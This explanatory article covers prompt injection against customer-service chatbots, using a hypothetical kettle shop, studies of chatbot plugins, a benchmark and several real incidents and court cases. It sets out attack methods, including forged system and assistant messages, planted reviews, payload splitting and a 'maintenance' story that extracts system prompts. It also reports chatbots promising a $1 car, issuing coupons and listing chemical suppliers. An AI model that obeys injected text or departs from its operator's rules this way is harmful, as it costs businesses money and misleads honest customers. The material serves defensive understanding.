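# Prompt injection in customer-service chatbots through retrieved content and user-controlled fields

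## How a support chatbot assembles its prompt

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows it as though the software's owner had written it. Customer-service chatbots are a natural target because they answer from text written by the company that runs them, the customer, and often third parties such as product reviewers. An attacker may get a chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions or say something embarrassing, or to pay out money if it has access to the company's systems.

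Small firms often install such a chatbot as a plugin, which passes messages between their website and a commercial model. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plugins and found their code on 10,417 websites in a web crawl from August 2024 and on 17,474 in one from April 2025. The sites include universities, local governments and some international airports, though not all of the chatbots work. The researchers checked 200 sites by hand and found a chatbot that answered on 125 of them.

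### The kettle shop

Suppose a shop sells kettles online. The shop is the operator, the company that deploys the chatbot and writes its instructions. The chatbot has three tools, which are functions in ordinary software that it can call. One looks up an order, one changes a delivery address, and one refunds up to £50.

A customer named Maya Hollis writes in about a leak. Before the model answers, the shop's software gathers text from several places and joins it into a single document, the assembled prompt. Her prompt might read as follows.

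| Part | Text | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "You are the kettle shop's support assistant. Answer only questions about our kettles, orders and deliveries. Follow the returns policy. You can look up an order, change a delivery address and refund up to £50." | The operator |
| Record: name | "Maya Hollis" | The customer, on the account form |
| Record: delivery note | "Leave with number 14, the bell is broken." | The customer, at checkout |
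| Record: last order | "Order 20817, Harbour kettle, £42, delivered 2 October" | The shop's order system |
| Retrieved passage 1 | "We refund faulty kettles within 30 days of delivery." | The operator |
| Retrieved passage 2 | "If the Harbour drips, check that the seal under the lid sits flat." | The operator, copying the manufacturer's leaflet |
| Retrieved passage 3 | "Four stars. Boils fast. Mine leaked from the base after a month and the shop was decent about it." | Anyone who can post a review |
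| Earlier messages | Maya asked whether the shop sells descaler, and the chatbot answered that it does, for £6. | The customer and the model |
| New question | "My Harbour kettle is leaking from the base. Can I have my money back?" | The customer |

The system prompt contains the operator's instructions and comes before the conversation. In the plugin that Kaya and colleagues found on the most sites, it also contains the tool descriptions, as it does here. The name and the delivery note are user-controlled fields. The shop's database stores them, but a customer wrote them, and a form that accepts "the bell is broken" will usually also accept unrelated text, such as instructions to the chatbot.

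Passage 3 is the only one that neither the shop nor Maya wrote. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) analyze a very similar case, a furniture retailer's support chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. They rate the risk of injected text in its retrieved material as low, on the stated assumption that the search does not cover product reviews. The kettle shop's search does cover them, though probably nobody there decided that it should. Many plugins offer a scraper that copies the operator's website into the chatbot's store of texts. When Kaya and colleagues tried these scrapers on real pages, the scrapers mostly removed the formatting and kept all the visible text, which on a product page includes the reviews.

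### From the prompt to a reply

The model receives the assembled prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. It computes how likely each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick, so the same prompt can lead the chatbot to refuse a refund in one run and grant it in another.

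Nothing in this procedure corresponds to the right-hand column of the table. The nearest thing is the message role, a label that marks text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, but the label is also made of tokens and sits in the same sequence as the text it marks. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models track these labels poorly and infer where a text comes from largely from how it sounds.

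The three passages got into the prompt through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a store of texts, here the knowledge base, for passages close to the question and adding them to the prompt. Before Maya wrote, software had split the shop's pages into passages and computed an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. When her question arrived, the software computed an embedding for it too and fetched the passages with the nearest embeddings. The model took no part in the search and received the results in its prompt.

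Cutting pages into passages can separate text from the heading that shows where it came from. For a simulated shop built from 35 product pages of a real water-bottle seller, Kaya and colleagues used passages of 600 tokens (roughly 450 English words), each overlapping the next by 300, in line with the settings of OpenAI's file search. A passage of that length can easily start in the manufacturer's description and end halfway through a reviewer's complaint, while the heading "Customer reviews" falls in another passage. The search measures how close a passage is to the question, regardless of who wrote it. Some plugins skip the search and copy the whole page the visitor has open into the prompt.

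The model can only produce text, so it calls a tool by writing a request for the shop's software to carry out. The prompt lists the available tools, the information each one requires and when to use it. To look up Maya's order, the model writes the name of the lookup tool and the number 20817 in an agreed format. The software detects the format, runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The model may then write a request to refund £42 on order 20817. The software issues the refund and adds a confirmation to the prompt, and on the third pass the model writes the sentence that Maya sees. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls a system that works in this loop an agent, and points out that hostile text anywhere in the material fed back to the model could redirect what the agent does next.

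The result of a lookup also becomes part of the prompt, and its text has its own authors. If order 20817 carried a gift message, whoever bought the kettle wrote some of the text the model read before it generated the refund request. The refund function then acts on output the model produced after reading everything in the table, including passage 3.

Tool use is spreading quickly among website chatbots. In April 2025, two months after the most common plugin introduced tools, Kaya and colleagues counted 144 chatbots that had them turned on. Forty-two of these used custom tools that the site's developers had defined, for tasks such as tracking an order or transferring the customer to a human. The researchers left custom tools out of their experiments because testing a live one might have triggered a real action.

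### What counts as prompt injection

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in a blog post of 12 September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had published examples in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained a competing instruction. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain a trick. Willison considered this a security problem because developers were already building products that added a customer's words to a fixed set of instructions. Within days, strangers got a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which replied to any mention of remote work, to recite its own instructions.

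In all these cases the attacker talked to the model directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the attacker instead plants text where the application will fetch it. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page the user had open, and it picked up instructions there that human visitors could not see.

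Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. Direct injection comes from the person using the chatbot, through the conversation. At the kettle shop, a customer might type a fake notice from head office saying that the 30-day limit no longer applies, and get a refund on a kettle she bought two years ago. Indirect injection comes through material that the application fetches. Someone might post a review of the Harbour kettle that includes an instruction for the chatbot to send anyone who asks about leaks to a "repair service" that the reviewer owns.

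The first attack costs the shop £42. The second harms Maya, who asked an honest question, and then the next customer with a leaking kettle, until somebody finds the review in the knowledge base. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call both kinds prompt injection, which is reasonable for engineers whose designs have to withstand either, but separating direct from indirect injection helps a shop work out whom to worry about. The distinction isn't always clear, though. An injection in a delivery note is indirect because the note reaches the model from the database, even if the person chatting wrote it. An attacker may also trick an innocent customer into pasting in a prepared text, which makes the injection direct even though the customer didn't write it.

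Jailbreaking, the term people most often confuse with prompt injection, means getting past the rules of the model's provider, such as OpenAI or Google. Somebody who coaxes the kettle chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent has jailbroken it, because the provider's rule against that applies with or without the shop. If he gets it to write his Python homework instead, he has broken no provider rule, since the same model writes Python for other people. Only the shop, which pays the bill, objects. Kaya and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by the number of parties involved. Jailbreaking sets an untrusted user against the provider, while injection involves a provider, a developer who trusts that provider's model, and an outsider.

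Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, but the security foundation OWASP treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. A success rate published under OWASP's broader definition may therefore include attacks that have nothing to do with an operator's instructions.

Models also make mistakes without an attacker. For example, the chatbot might tell Maya that she has 60 days to return the kettle when the policy in its prompt gives her 30. Greshake and colleagues list early cases of this sort, including search chatbots that got facts wrong and a newly launched Bing Chat whose unsettling replies led Microsoft to limit the length of conversations. The line between error and injection is less clear if a reviewer writes in good faith that the shop will take a kettle back whatever the date, and the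 model repeats this as policy. OWASP counts a user's input as direct injection even when its effect was unintended, and by that logic an innocent review can also be an injection.

Ordinary software flaws are a separate problem. For example, a shop's website might show any order to any visitor who changes the number in the address bar. No model is involved, and a programmer can fix the flaw by checking who is logged in. In a chatbot, a lookup tool with the same missing check will return a stranger's order to anyone who gets the model to request it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat that as poor implementation, which the shop can avoid by making customers prove who they are or by limiting each session to one customer's data.

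### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on websites that keep their data in a database. Software uses the SQL language to send commands to a database. A careless programmer builds the command by joining strings, so that a search for a customer named Hollis becomes `select * from customers where surname = 'Hollis'`. A customer named O'Neill then breaks the search by accident, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname and parses the rest as part of the command. An attacker does this on purpose, adding a command after the apostrophe, perhaps one that deletes the table.

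As with the assembled prompt, SQL injection is possible because software pastes an outsider's words into text that a machine will act on. But SQL injection has a fix, the parameterised query. The programmer writes `select * from customers where surname = ?` and supplies the surname separately. The database parses the command before the surname is filled in, so it treats whatever arrives as a surname, even if it looks like a command to delete something.

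Willison at first hoped that language models could have one input for instructions and another for data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had these separate inputs, and injection through the data input still worked. Goodside suggested quoting untrusted text according to strict rules, much as programmers used to protect SQL commands, but somebody soon appeared to have found a way around that too. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to his original post calling the two-input solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

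*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on the website of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, argues that the comparison misleads the people who know web security best, because they expect a fix at the root. Its author is David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. SQL injection can be fixed that way because a database handles commands and data differently, but a language model has no such difference to enforce: "there is only ever 'next token'". Separate input boxes change little if their contents end up in one sequence of tokens. Training a model to prefer instructions over data, marking the data and scanning for attacks are all attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

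He thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, though this is a judgement about today's models rather than a proof. He still recommends marking external text because it makes attacks harder, but in his view an operator cannot fix the problem once and forget it.

David C prefers a different idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a component with authority that someone without authority manipulates into using it on their behalf. The person who reviewed the Harbour kettle can't issue refunds, but the chatbot can. If text in the review causes the chatbot to request a refund, the refund function receives a well-formed request from a component that is allowed to make one. He advises operators to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. At the kettle shop, if the functions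 behind the tools do no checking of their own, an attacker could refund up to £50 on any order and redirect parcels to any address.

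## Attacks typed into the chat by the customer

A customer attacks the kettle shop's chatbot directly by typing into the chat, although some websites also let him tamper with earlier messages. He usually wants free use of the model, a discount or refund that the policy doesn't allow, or a look at the shop's confidential instructions. The shop bears most of the cost. Free use adds a little to its computing bill, while an undue refund costs it as much as the chatbot can pay out.

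### Free use of the model

Free use of the model is the easiest of these for an attacker to get, because the reply itself is what they want. Once the model has written their Python script, they don't need to trigger a tool or persuade an employee.

In the spring of 2026, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that McDonald's support assistant would debug Python code. Fast Company found that the Instagram posts all used the same image. An unnamed source told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots and videos were probably fake. The source's account is weak evidence, but a single copied image is weaker still, so there is little reason to believe the claim.

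A nearly identical story spread in March 2026 about Pepper, Chipotle's ordering bot, but this case is harder to judge. Sally Evans, a Chipotle spokeswoman, said that the viral post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes later events that are hard to reconcile with her statement. A developer named Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat function communicated with its server and wrote software that used the server directly. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, connected Pepper to an open-source coding tool and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle then changed its product so that this no longer worked.

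Something behind Pepper could probably write code that month, even if the original screenshot was fake. Without a generative model, a coding tool connected to Pepper would have been useless, and Chipotle would have had little to fix. However, Gizmodo doesn't describe trying the tool, and it reports that Pepper ran on Amelia, a conversation system it contrasts with newer bots powered by ChatGPT.

Whether this was prompt injection depends on Pepper's instructions, which Chipotle has not published. If they limited Pepper to food orders, the plain coding question it answered counts as direct injection, even though nobody used a trick, because it made the model depart from its instructions. If they set no such limit, the developers simply used what Chipotle had left open. Soltan's route around the chat window is ordinary reverse engineering in either case. The kettle shop's system prompt does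 set such a limit, so any homework the chatbot does there is a departure from its instructions, even if the student simply asks for help.

The evidence is better for Rufus, the shopping assistant that Amazon renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. According to Fast Company, users got it to produce material unrelated to shopping between late 2025 and early 2026. In one test by researchers, Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing and then listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals. In another, it wrote out ways for minors to buy alcohol illegally. Reddit users claimed that Amazon screened out general requests with a simple keyword filter, and that they got past it by arguing with the bot or telling it not to refuse. They also said that Rufus ran on Claude, which Amazon lists among the models behind it. Their claims about the filter and how they got past it are unconfirmed.

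Journalists got similar results when they tested another Amazon bot themselves. 404 Media's *Amazon's Hidden Chatbot Recommends Nazi Books and Lies About Amazon Working Conditions* describes a review-search tool that also wrote a job application cover letter with invented work experience. This makes the Rufus reports more believable but doesn't prove them.

The cover letter is the clearest example of injection in this group. The list of chemical suppliers looks more like a jailbreak, and the refusal to find a piece of clothing is just a malfunction.

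Nobody has published a figure for what this costs. Fast Company, citing researchers at the security firm Lasso, reports that off-topic use of Rufus ran up hefty processing bills. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, told Gizmodo that the activity didn't meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs. Both could be right about different users. Answering a student's one homework question costs almost nothing, but a tool like ChipotlAI Max lets any number of programmers send requests all day. Dezendorf's page also explained how to build the same kind of tool on the chatbots of Home Depot, Sephora and others.

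The law may not help the operator much. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, compared using Pepper this way to taking too many free samples at Costco. Lev-Aritz saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's invitation for others to copy him, because it shows intent. A small shop would probably gain more by limiting messages per visitor than by suing.

### Discounts and refunds

A customer who wants money has to do more than get a promise from the chatbot, because the promise is worth nothing until a tool, a checkout, an employee or a court acts on it.

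The best-known attempt took place in December 2023 on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership whose sales bot used ChatGPT. A user named Bakke first instructed the bot to agree with everything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which sells for more than $76,000. The bot accepted and added "no takesies backsies". His first message led the bot to accept, because it stayed in the assembled prompt and the model read it again together with the offer.

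According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the dealership did not honour Bakke's deal and shut the bot down after crowds of imitators arrived. Other visitors had used the same bot for free to get Python scripts and recommendations of rival makes, according to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*. Motor1's own reporters failed to buy a Bronco for $1, though the chatbots did suggest a Land Rover Defender instead.

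The evidence for the Tahoe deal consists of screenshots. When The Autopian tested the vendor's chatbots about a day later, they refused anything unrelated to cars, and the magazine said it couldn't prove that the earlier exchanges were real. The vendor's reaction removes most of the doubt. Fullpath, which supplied such bots to hundreds of dealerships, took this one offline, and its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told reporters that most people had failed to get it off its script. In Futurism's account he meant this as a defence, but he was also admitting that some people had succeeded. The trouble seems to have surprised him. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) opens with him listening to a podcast on a Sunday when an unusual alert came in.

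A British customer reportedly got a little further than Bakke. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts how the customer spent an hour persuading a small firm's chatbot to offer a discount and then raise it to 80%, and the bot wrote him a coupon code. The bot had no authority to give discounts, and the firm's ordering system rejected the code. He still paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments, where a person might have honoured it. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. The story rests on a single Reddit post from February 2026, so it illustrates the attack but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

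In both cases the chatbot could only write text, and the business could still say no. The kettle shop has given up that protection for sums up to £50 because its software pays before anyone reads the conversation. If the attacker redirects another customer's parcel, or takes over that customer's account in a more powerful system, the customer suffers the loss first.

### Whether a company must keep its chatbot's promises

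Reports on the $1 Tahoe often mention Air Canada too, because a tribunal made the airline pay for something its chatbot had said, but that case involved no attack. In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, and the airline refused.

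In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.

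Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, but Bakke would struggle to use the ruling. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Someone who manipulates a chatbot might prove the first three, including negligence, since a company that lets strangers dictate its chatbot's answers has arguably been careless. But he could hardly claim that he reasonably relied on the chatbot's agreement when he had just instructed it to agree with him.

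Bakke would also have trouble showing a loss. The tribunal set out to put Moffatt in the position he would have been in without the false statement, and it accepted that he would not have flown at the last minute had he known the full price. Without the bot's statement, Bakke would have kept his dollar and not received a Tahoe, which is also what happened.

The ruling is more useful to victims of injection than to attackers. Suppose a planted review caused the kettle shop's chatbot to tell Maya that she had 60 days to return her kettle. Her position would be roughly the same as Moffatt's, because she too had asked an honest question on the company's own website. The shop could reply that it had taken reasonable care, and a tribunal would then have to decide, without guidance from *Moffatt*, how much protection against injection reasonable care requires.

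Hinojosa prefers to rely on apparent authority, a doctrine that binds a business to what it leads customers to believe its agent may do, even if it privately told the agent otherwise. This could make a company keep a promise, whereas misrepresentation only compensates for a false statement. She argues that the business chose the chatbot, gave it an official role and can supervise it, while the customer can't tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. She rejects the objection that liability would slow innovation, arguing that firms would make their chatbots more accurate and keep human review. But the doctrine protects only reasonable belief, and she regards the 80% discount as an easier case because of how the customer behaved. The hard cases lie between that customer's and Moffatt's. For example, a customer who twice asks the bot for a slightly better price is haggling, and people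 can haggle with human sales staff without losing the right to the price they agree on.

On 12 May 2026 a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, came closer to the question of manipulation when it ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked, the company's chatbot had said that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither was. Aesthetify's website had never made that claim, and the company said the chatbot drew only on the company's own web pages and FAQs.

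The judges treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case. They found that Aesthetify had enough control over the bot and pointed out that, after the complaint, it had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist". Because the questions in this case were neutral, they expressly left open whether the result would differ if a user had provoked a false answer with a slanted question. The ruling is not final, and the company may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

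No similar American decision appeared to exist in June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation and the other side's share of the fault, which would presumably include a customer's manipulation of the chatbot.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another firm supplies it. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) uses refund handling as one of its examples but doesn't discuss customers who set out to deceive the agent. For now, a shop should expect to be held responsible for what its chatbot tells honest customers. It has a good but largely untested argument that it isn't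 responsible for what the chatbot tells customers who set out to deceive it.

### A benchmark of profit-seeking customers

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tried to measure how often such attempts succeed, using simulated support chats in ten service areas, among them an airline, a hotel, a bank, a car dealer and a healthcare portal. Each area had its own system prompt and ten hostile messages, which asked for things like a waived fare difference, a free room upgrade or another person's records. DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 each answered all 100 messages. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and Zhang counted scores of 4 and 5 as successes for the attacker.

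Attacks succeeded most often against the airline, at about 56%, followed by the hotel at 28%. The success rates for the bank, the car dealer and an electronics retailer's hotline were between roughly 13% and 17%, and those for housing, healthcare and a second-hand marketplace were between 2% and 6%.

Zhang also compared five techniques, using a regression to even out differences between service areas, models and judges.

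| Technique | What the message does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Breaks the request into harmless-looking pieces and asks the model to join them and carry out the result | 26.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | Adds nonsense characters or a link to the request | 19.3% |
| Role play | Claims to come from a manager, or gives the model a role with more authority | 12.3% |
| Obfuscation | Hides the request in an encoding, emoji or odd spacing | 12.3% |
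| Instruction override | Tells the model to forget its rules | 10.2% |

The bluntest approach, telling the model to forget its rules, was the least successful. Attacks succeeded most often against DeepSeek (26.5%), followed by GPT-5 (22.5%), Gemini (14.0%), GPT-4o (8.5%) and Claude (6.5%). The 95% intervals for DeepSeek (21–32%) and GPT-5 (16–26%) overlap considerably, so the order of those two could be due to chance. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is an older model from the same company.

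The ranking of service areas should be treated with caution because the messages, the seriousness of their requests, and the system prompts all differ between areas. Most of the healthcare messages try to get medical records sent to someone, which a model might refuse under any system prompt, while the airline examples ask for waived fares and refunds. The low rate for healthcare may therefore reflect the requests more than the setting. The online store's system prompt also forbids the model to change roles or follow encoded instructions, two of the techniques being tested, while the airline's prompt has no such rule.

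Most of the prompts also tell the model to follow company policy and keep goodwill gestures "within caps" without stating the policy or the caps. A model that waives a fare under such a prompt may be guessing what the policy allows. The kettle shop's chatbot, by contrast, has a written 30-day rule, which a refund on a two-year-old kettle clearly breaks.

The scores are somewhat uncertain. The two judges ranked the techniques almost identically, but each also graded its own replies. The Claude judge sometimes refused to score messages with hidden content. Zhang writes in the main text that these missing scores were filled in by hand, but in an appendix that they were left out.

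The larger problem is that these customers and companies were simulated. The models had no tools, and a reply scored 4, a success, if the model agreed to comply but admitted it had no access. Bakke's chatbot would also have scored at least 4, even though he got nothing. In a live shop, the same promise might fail at the checkout, as the British coupon code did, or lead to a payment within seconds. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these outcomes, so 56% is not the share of attacks that would cost an airline money.

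Real attacks could also succeed more often than the simulated ones. Zhang counted only the first reply to a single message, to keep the comparison clean, whereas the British customer kept going for an hour and Bakke primed the chatbot before making his offer. A live customer can also start a new conversation whenever one goes badly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a shop that knows who is logged in may notice repeated requests for the same refund. Even so, the success rate per message is a poor measure of what one determined person can get.

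The benchmark also can't show how many real customers would attempt an attack, because its customers are simulated. Most people who write to a shop want help with a product. The expected loss depends on how many customers attack, how often the attack results in a payment rather than just a promise of one, and how much the shop recovers afterwards. The benchmark measures none of these. Zhang reasonably presents the results as a guide to which areas and techniques to test first.

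### Reading the hidden instructions

Some customers try to make the model print its system prompt. This attack requires no tool, because the text is already in the model's context. All ten of Zhang's system prompts forbid the model to reveal its instructions or internal details, but the ban is only another instruction in the prompt, and the model may not follow it.

A customer who asks a chatbot for its instructions may not get the real ones. The model can generate plausible substitutes, and the customer has no original to compare them with. If several fresh conversations produce the same unusual wording, the customer can be fairly confident that the text is real.

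There is less evidence about this aim than about the other two. Zhang labels the weakest technique "prompt leakage" when reporting the results, but the published examples in that group are requests for refunds, free products or private information rather than the system prompt, so the 10.2% shouldn't be read as a leak rate. Zhang also mentions PLeak, a method that automates the search for messages that extract system prompts.

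How much a leaked prompt harms the operator depends on what the operator wrote in it. The kettle shop's prompt contains a returns rule that customers can already read on the website, so leaking that does no harm. It also contains the £50 refund limit and the list of tools, from which a customer seeking a refund can learn what to ask for and how much. Leaking a password or a supplier's price would do damage by itself, which the shop can avoid by leaving them out of the prompt.

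A chatbot can disclose details about itself without leaking a secret. The Reddit users who worked out that Rufus ran on Claude learned something that Amazon now publishes. If a customer asks the kettle chatbot what it can do and it replies that it can refund up to £50, it reveals a detail of its instructions, but the shop never told it to keep that detail secret. The model hasn't departed from its instructions, so the reply isn't an injection by the definition used here. An operator that wants the limit kept secret has to say so in the prompt, and is safer still if the refund function enforces a limit that the model doesn't know.

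## Message roles and forged conversation history

Text that a customer types into the chat normally carries the user label. This limits what an attacker can do, because developers train their models to rank the shop's instructions above the customer's. On thousands of websites, however, a visitor could pass off their own text as the shop's instructions or as something the chatbot had already said.

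### How models learn to rank messages

Commercial models distinguish four message roles. In the kettle shop's prompt, the £50 refund limit is in a system message, Maya's question about descaler is in a user message, the chatbot's answer that it costs £6 is in an assistant message, and the lookup result for order 20817 is in a tool message. Retrieved passages belong under the tool role, although many plugins put them elsewhere.

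In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. They proposed training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. System messages rank above user messages, and tool output ranks lowest. If a customer asks for an answer in French, the model should comply because the request conflicts with no other instruction. But if the customer asks for a refund on a two-year-old kettle, and the returns policy in the system message doesn't allow it, the model should follow the policy.

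The first version used GPT-3.5 and three levels of privilege. The model trained on artificial conversations with conflicting instructions, learning first from example replies that handled the conflict correctly and then from human ratings of its own replies. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that none of the methods published since then trains a model on more than four levels or penalises a serious violation more heavily than a trivial one. These methods therefore give a model the same correction for breaking a rule about tone as for letting a tool result override a safety rule.

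Models also learn the ranking from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this data now includes many logged conversations in which the assistant almost always follows the system message. A model trained on enough of these logs will tend to do the same, even if no one trains it specifically to.

All this training depends on the application labelling each text correctly, because the model can't check the labels. If the shop's software passes on a customer's text as a system message, the training makes the model more likely to obey it. For this reason, *When Context Gets Root* treats correct labelling as a security requirement. Ye and colleagues found that models judge where a text comes from largely by how it sounds, a separate weakness that remains even when every label is correct.

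### How a visitor forges a conversation

The model keeps no memory between replies, so the software has to resend the whole conversation each time the customer writes. Between messages, the shop's server or the model's provider can store the conversation, or the software can leave it in the customer's browser, which sends it back with each new message. If the browser stores it, the customer can edit the conversation before sending it.

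In a study accepted by the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Kaya and colleagues looked for this flaw in 17 plugins. Seven work only with WordPress, a popular system for building websites, and ten are commercial products that work on any site. They left out enterprise products such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they considered less prone to such flaws, so the results mainly describe software for small organisations. The researchers installed each plugin on a test site of their own and read the traffic between browser and server.

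Eight of the plugins had the browser send some or all of the conversation history, and none of them checked whether the visitor had changed it. About 8,000 of the 10,417 websites in the study used one of these eight plugins.

Suppose the kettle shop used such a plugin. An attacker could add an assistant message in which the chatbot appears to have checked his order and approved a refund, and then ask when the money will arrive. He could also add a system message that extends the refund period to two years. The plugin would send both messages to the model along with the shop's real system prompt, so the model would receive two system messages with different refund periods and nothing to indicate which one the shop wrote.

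Seven of the eight plugins accepted both forged system messages and forged assistant messages, and one accepted only forged assistant messages. Whether a forged system message works also depends on the model. OpenAI's models allow system messages anywhere in a conversation, while Anthropic's and Google's allow only one, at the top, so a request with an extra system message usually returns an error. Forged assistant messages work with all three providers.

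The shop owner would have trouble discovering the attack afterwards. None of the eight plugins showed forged messages in the dashboard where the owner reads past conversations. With some of the WordPress plugins, an owner who knew to look could find the messages in OpenAI's logs.

### What the forged label adds

Kaya and colleagues first tested forged messages on live websites. They randomly picked 300 sites that used the most common plugin and tried to get each chatbot to print its system prompt. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites. They then forged an earlier message claiming that the chatbot was under maintenance and should show its instructions to developers. This worked on 56% of the sites when the forgery was labeled as a system message and on 55% when it was labeled as an assistant message. Altogether they obtained prompts from 219 sites, or 73%, so each label worked on roughly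 fifty chatbots where the other failed.

The jump from 1% to 56% overstates the effect of the forged label, because the plain request also lacked the maintenance story. The researchers didn't test that story on live sites as an ordinary user message.

They also had no originals to compare the leaked prompts with. They counted an attempt as successful when the reply contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot, which a model could have made up. However, 31% of the prompts were exact copies of templates that the plugin's maker had published, and a model is unlikely to invent those word for word. Most of the prompts contained nothing secret, so the website owners probably suffered little harm from this leak.

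The laboratory experiments separate the effects of the role label and the story. The researchers built a simulated chatbot for the water-bottle shop and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They put the same hostile instructions in a system, assistant or user message, under three system prompts, and ran each combination ten times. The table shows how often the model revealed its system prompt, averaged over the three prompts.

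| Models | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User message |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (5 models) | 58% | 31% | 4% |
| Anthropic (3 models) | not possible | 11% | 0% |
| Google (3 models) | not possible | 86% | 29% |
| All 11 models | OpenAI only | 40% | 10% |

The role label matters even when the story stays the same. For OpenAI's models, the only ones tested in all three roles, moving the same instructions from a user message to a system message raised the success rate from 4% to 58%. Almost all the successful user messages came under the loosest of the three system prompts. The two stricter prompts stopped nearly all user-message attacks but gave little protection against forged messages.

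The averages hide large differences between models. With a forged system message, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 revealed the prompt in 87 of 90 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini never did. Depending on its model, a shop would therefore have been either almost completely exposed or apparently safe. Each setting had only ten runs, so the absence of leaks does not establish that a model is safe. A model that leaks a quarter of the time would still produce no leaks in about one of every 18 sets of ten runs.

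The researchers also tested whether an attacker could misuse a tool. The simulated chatbot could notify one channel of the company's Slack, a workplace messaging service, when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attack tried to make it send a malicious link to a company-wide channel instead. Averaged over the three system prompts, OpenAI's models did this in 1% of runs after a user message, 25% after a forged assistant message and 43% after a forged system message. The Gemini models did it every time after a user message, so forging could not have helped an attacker there; it helps most against models that otherwise rank messages correctly by role.

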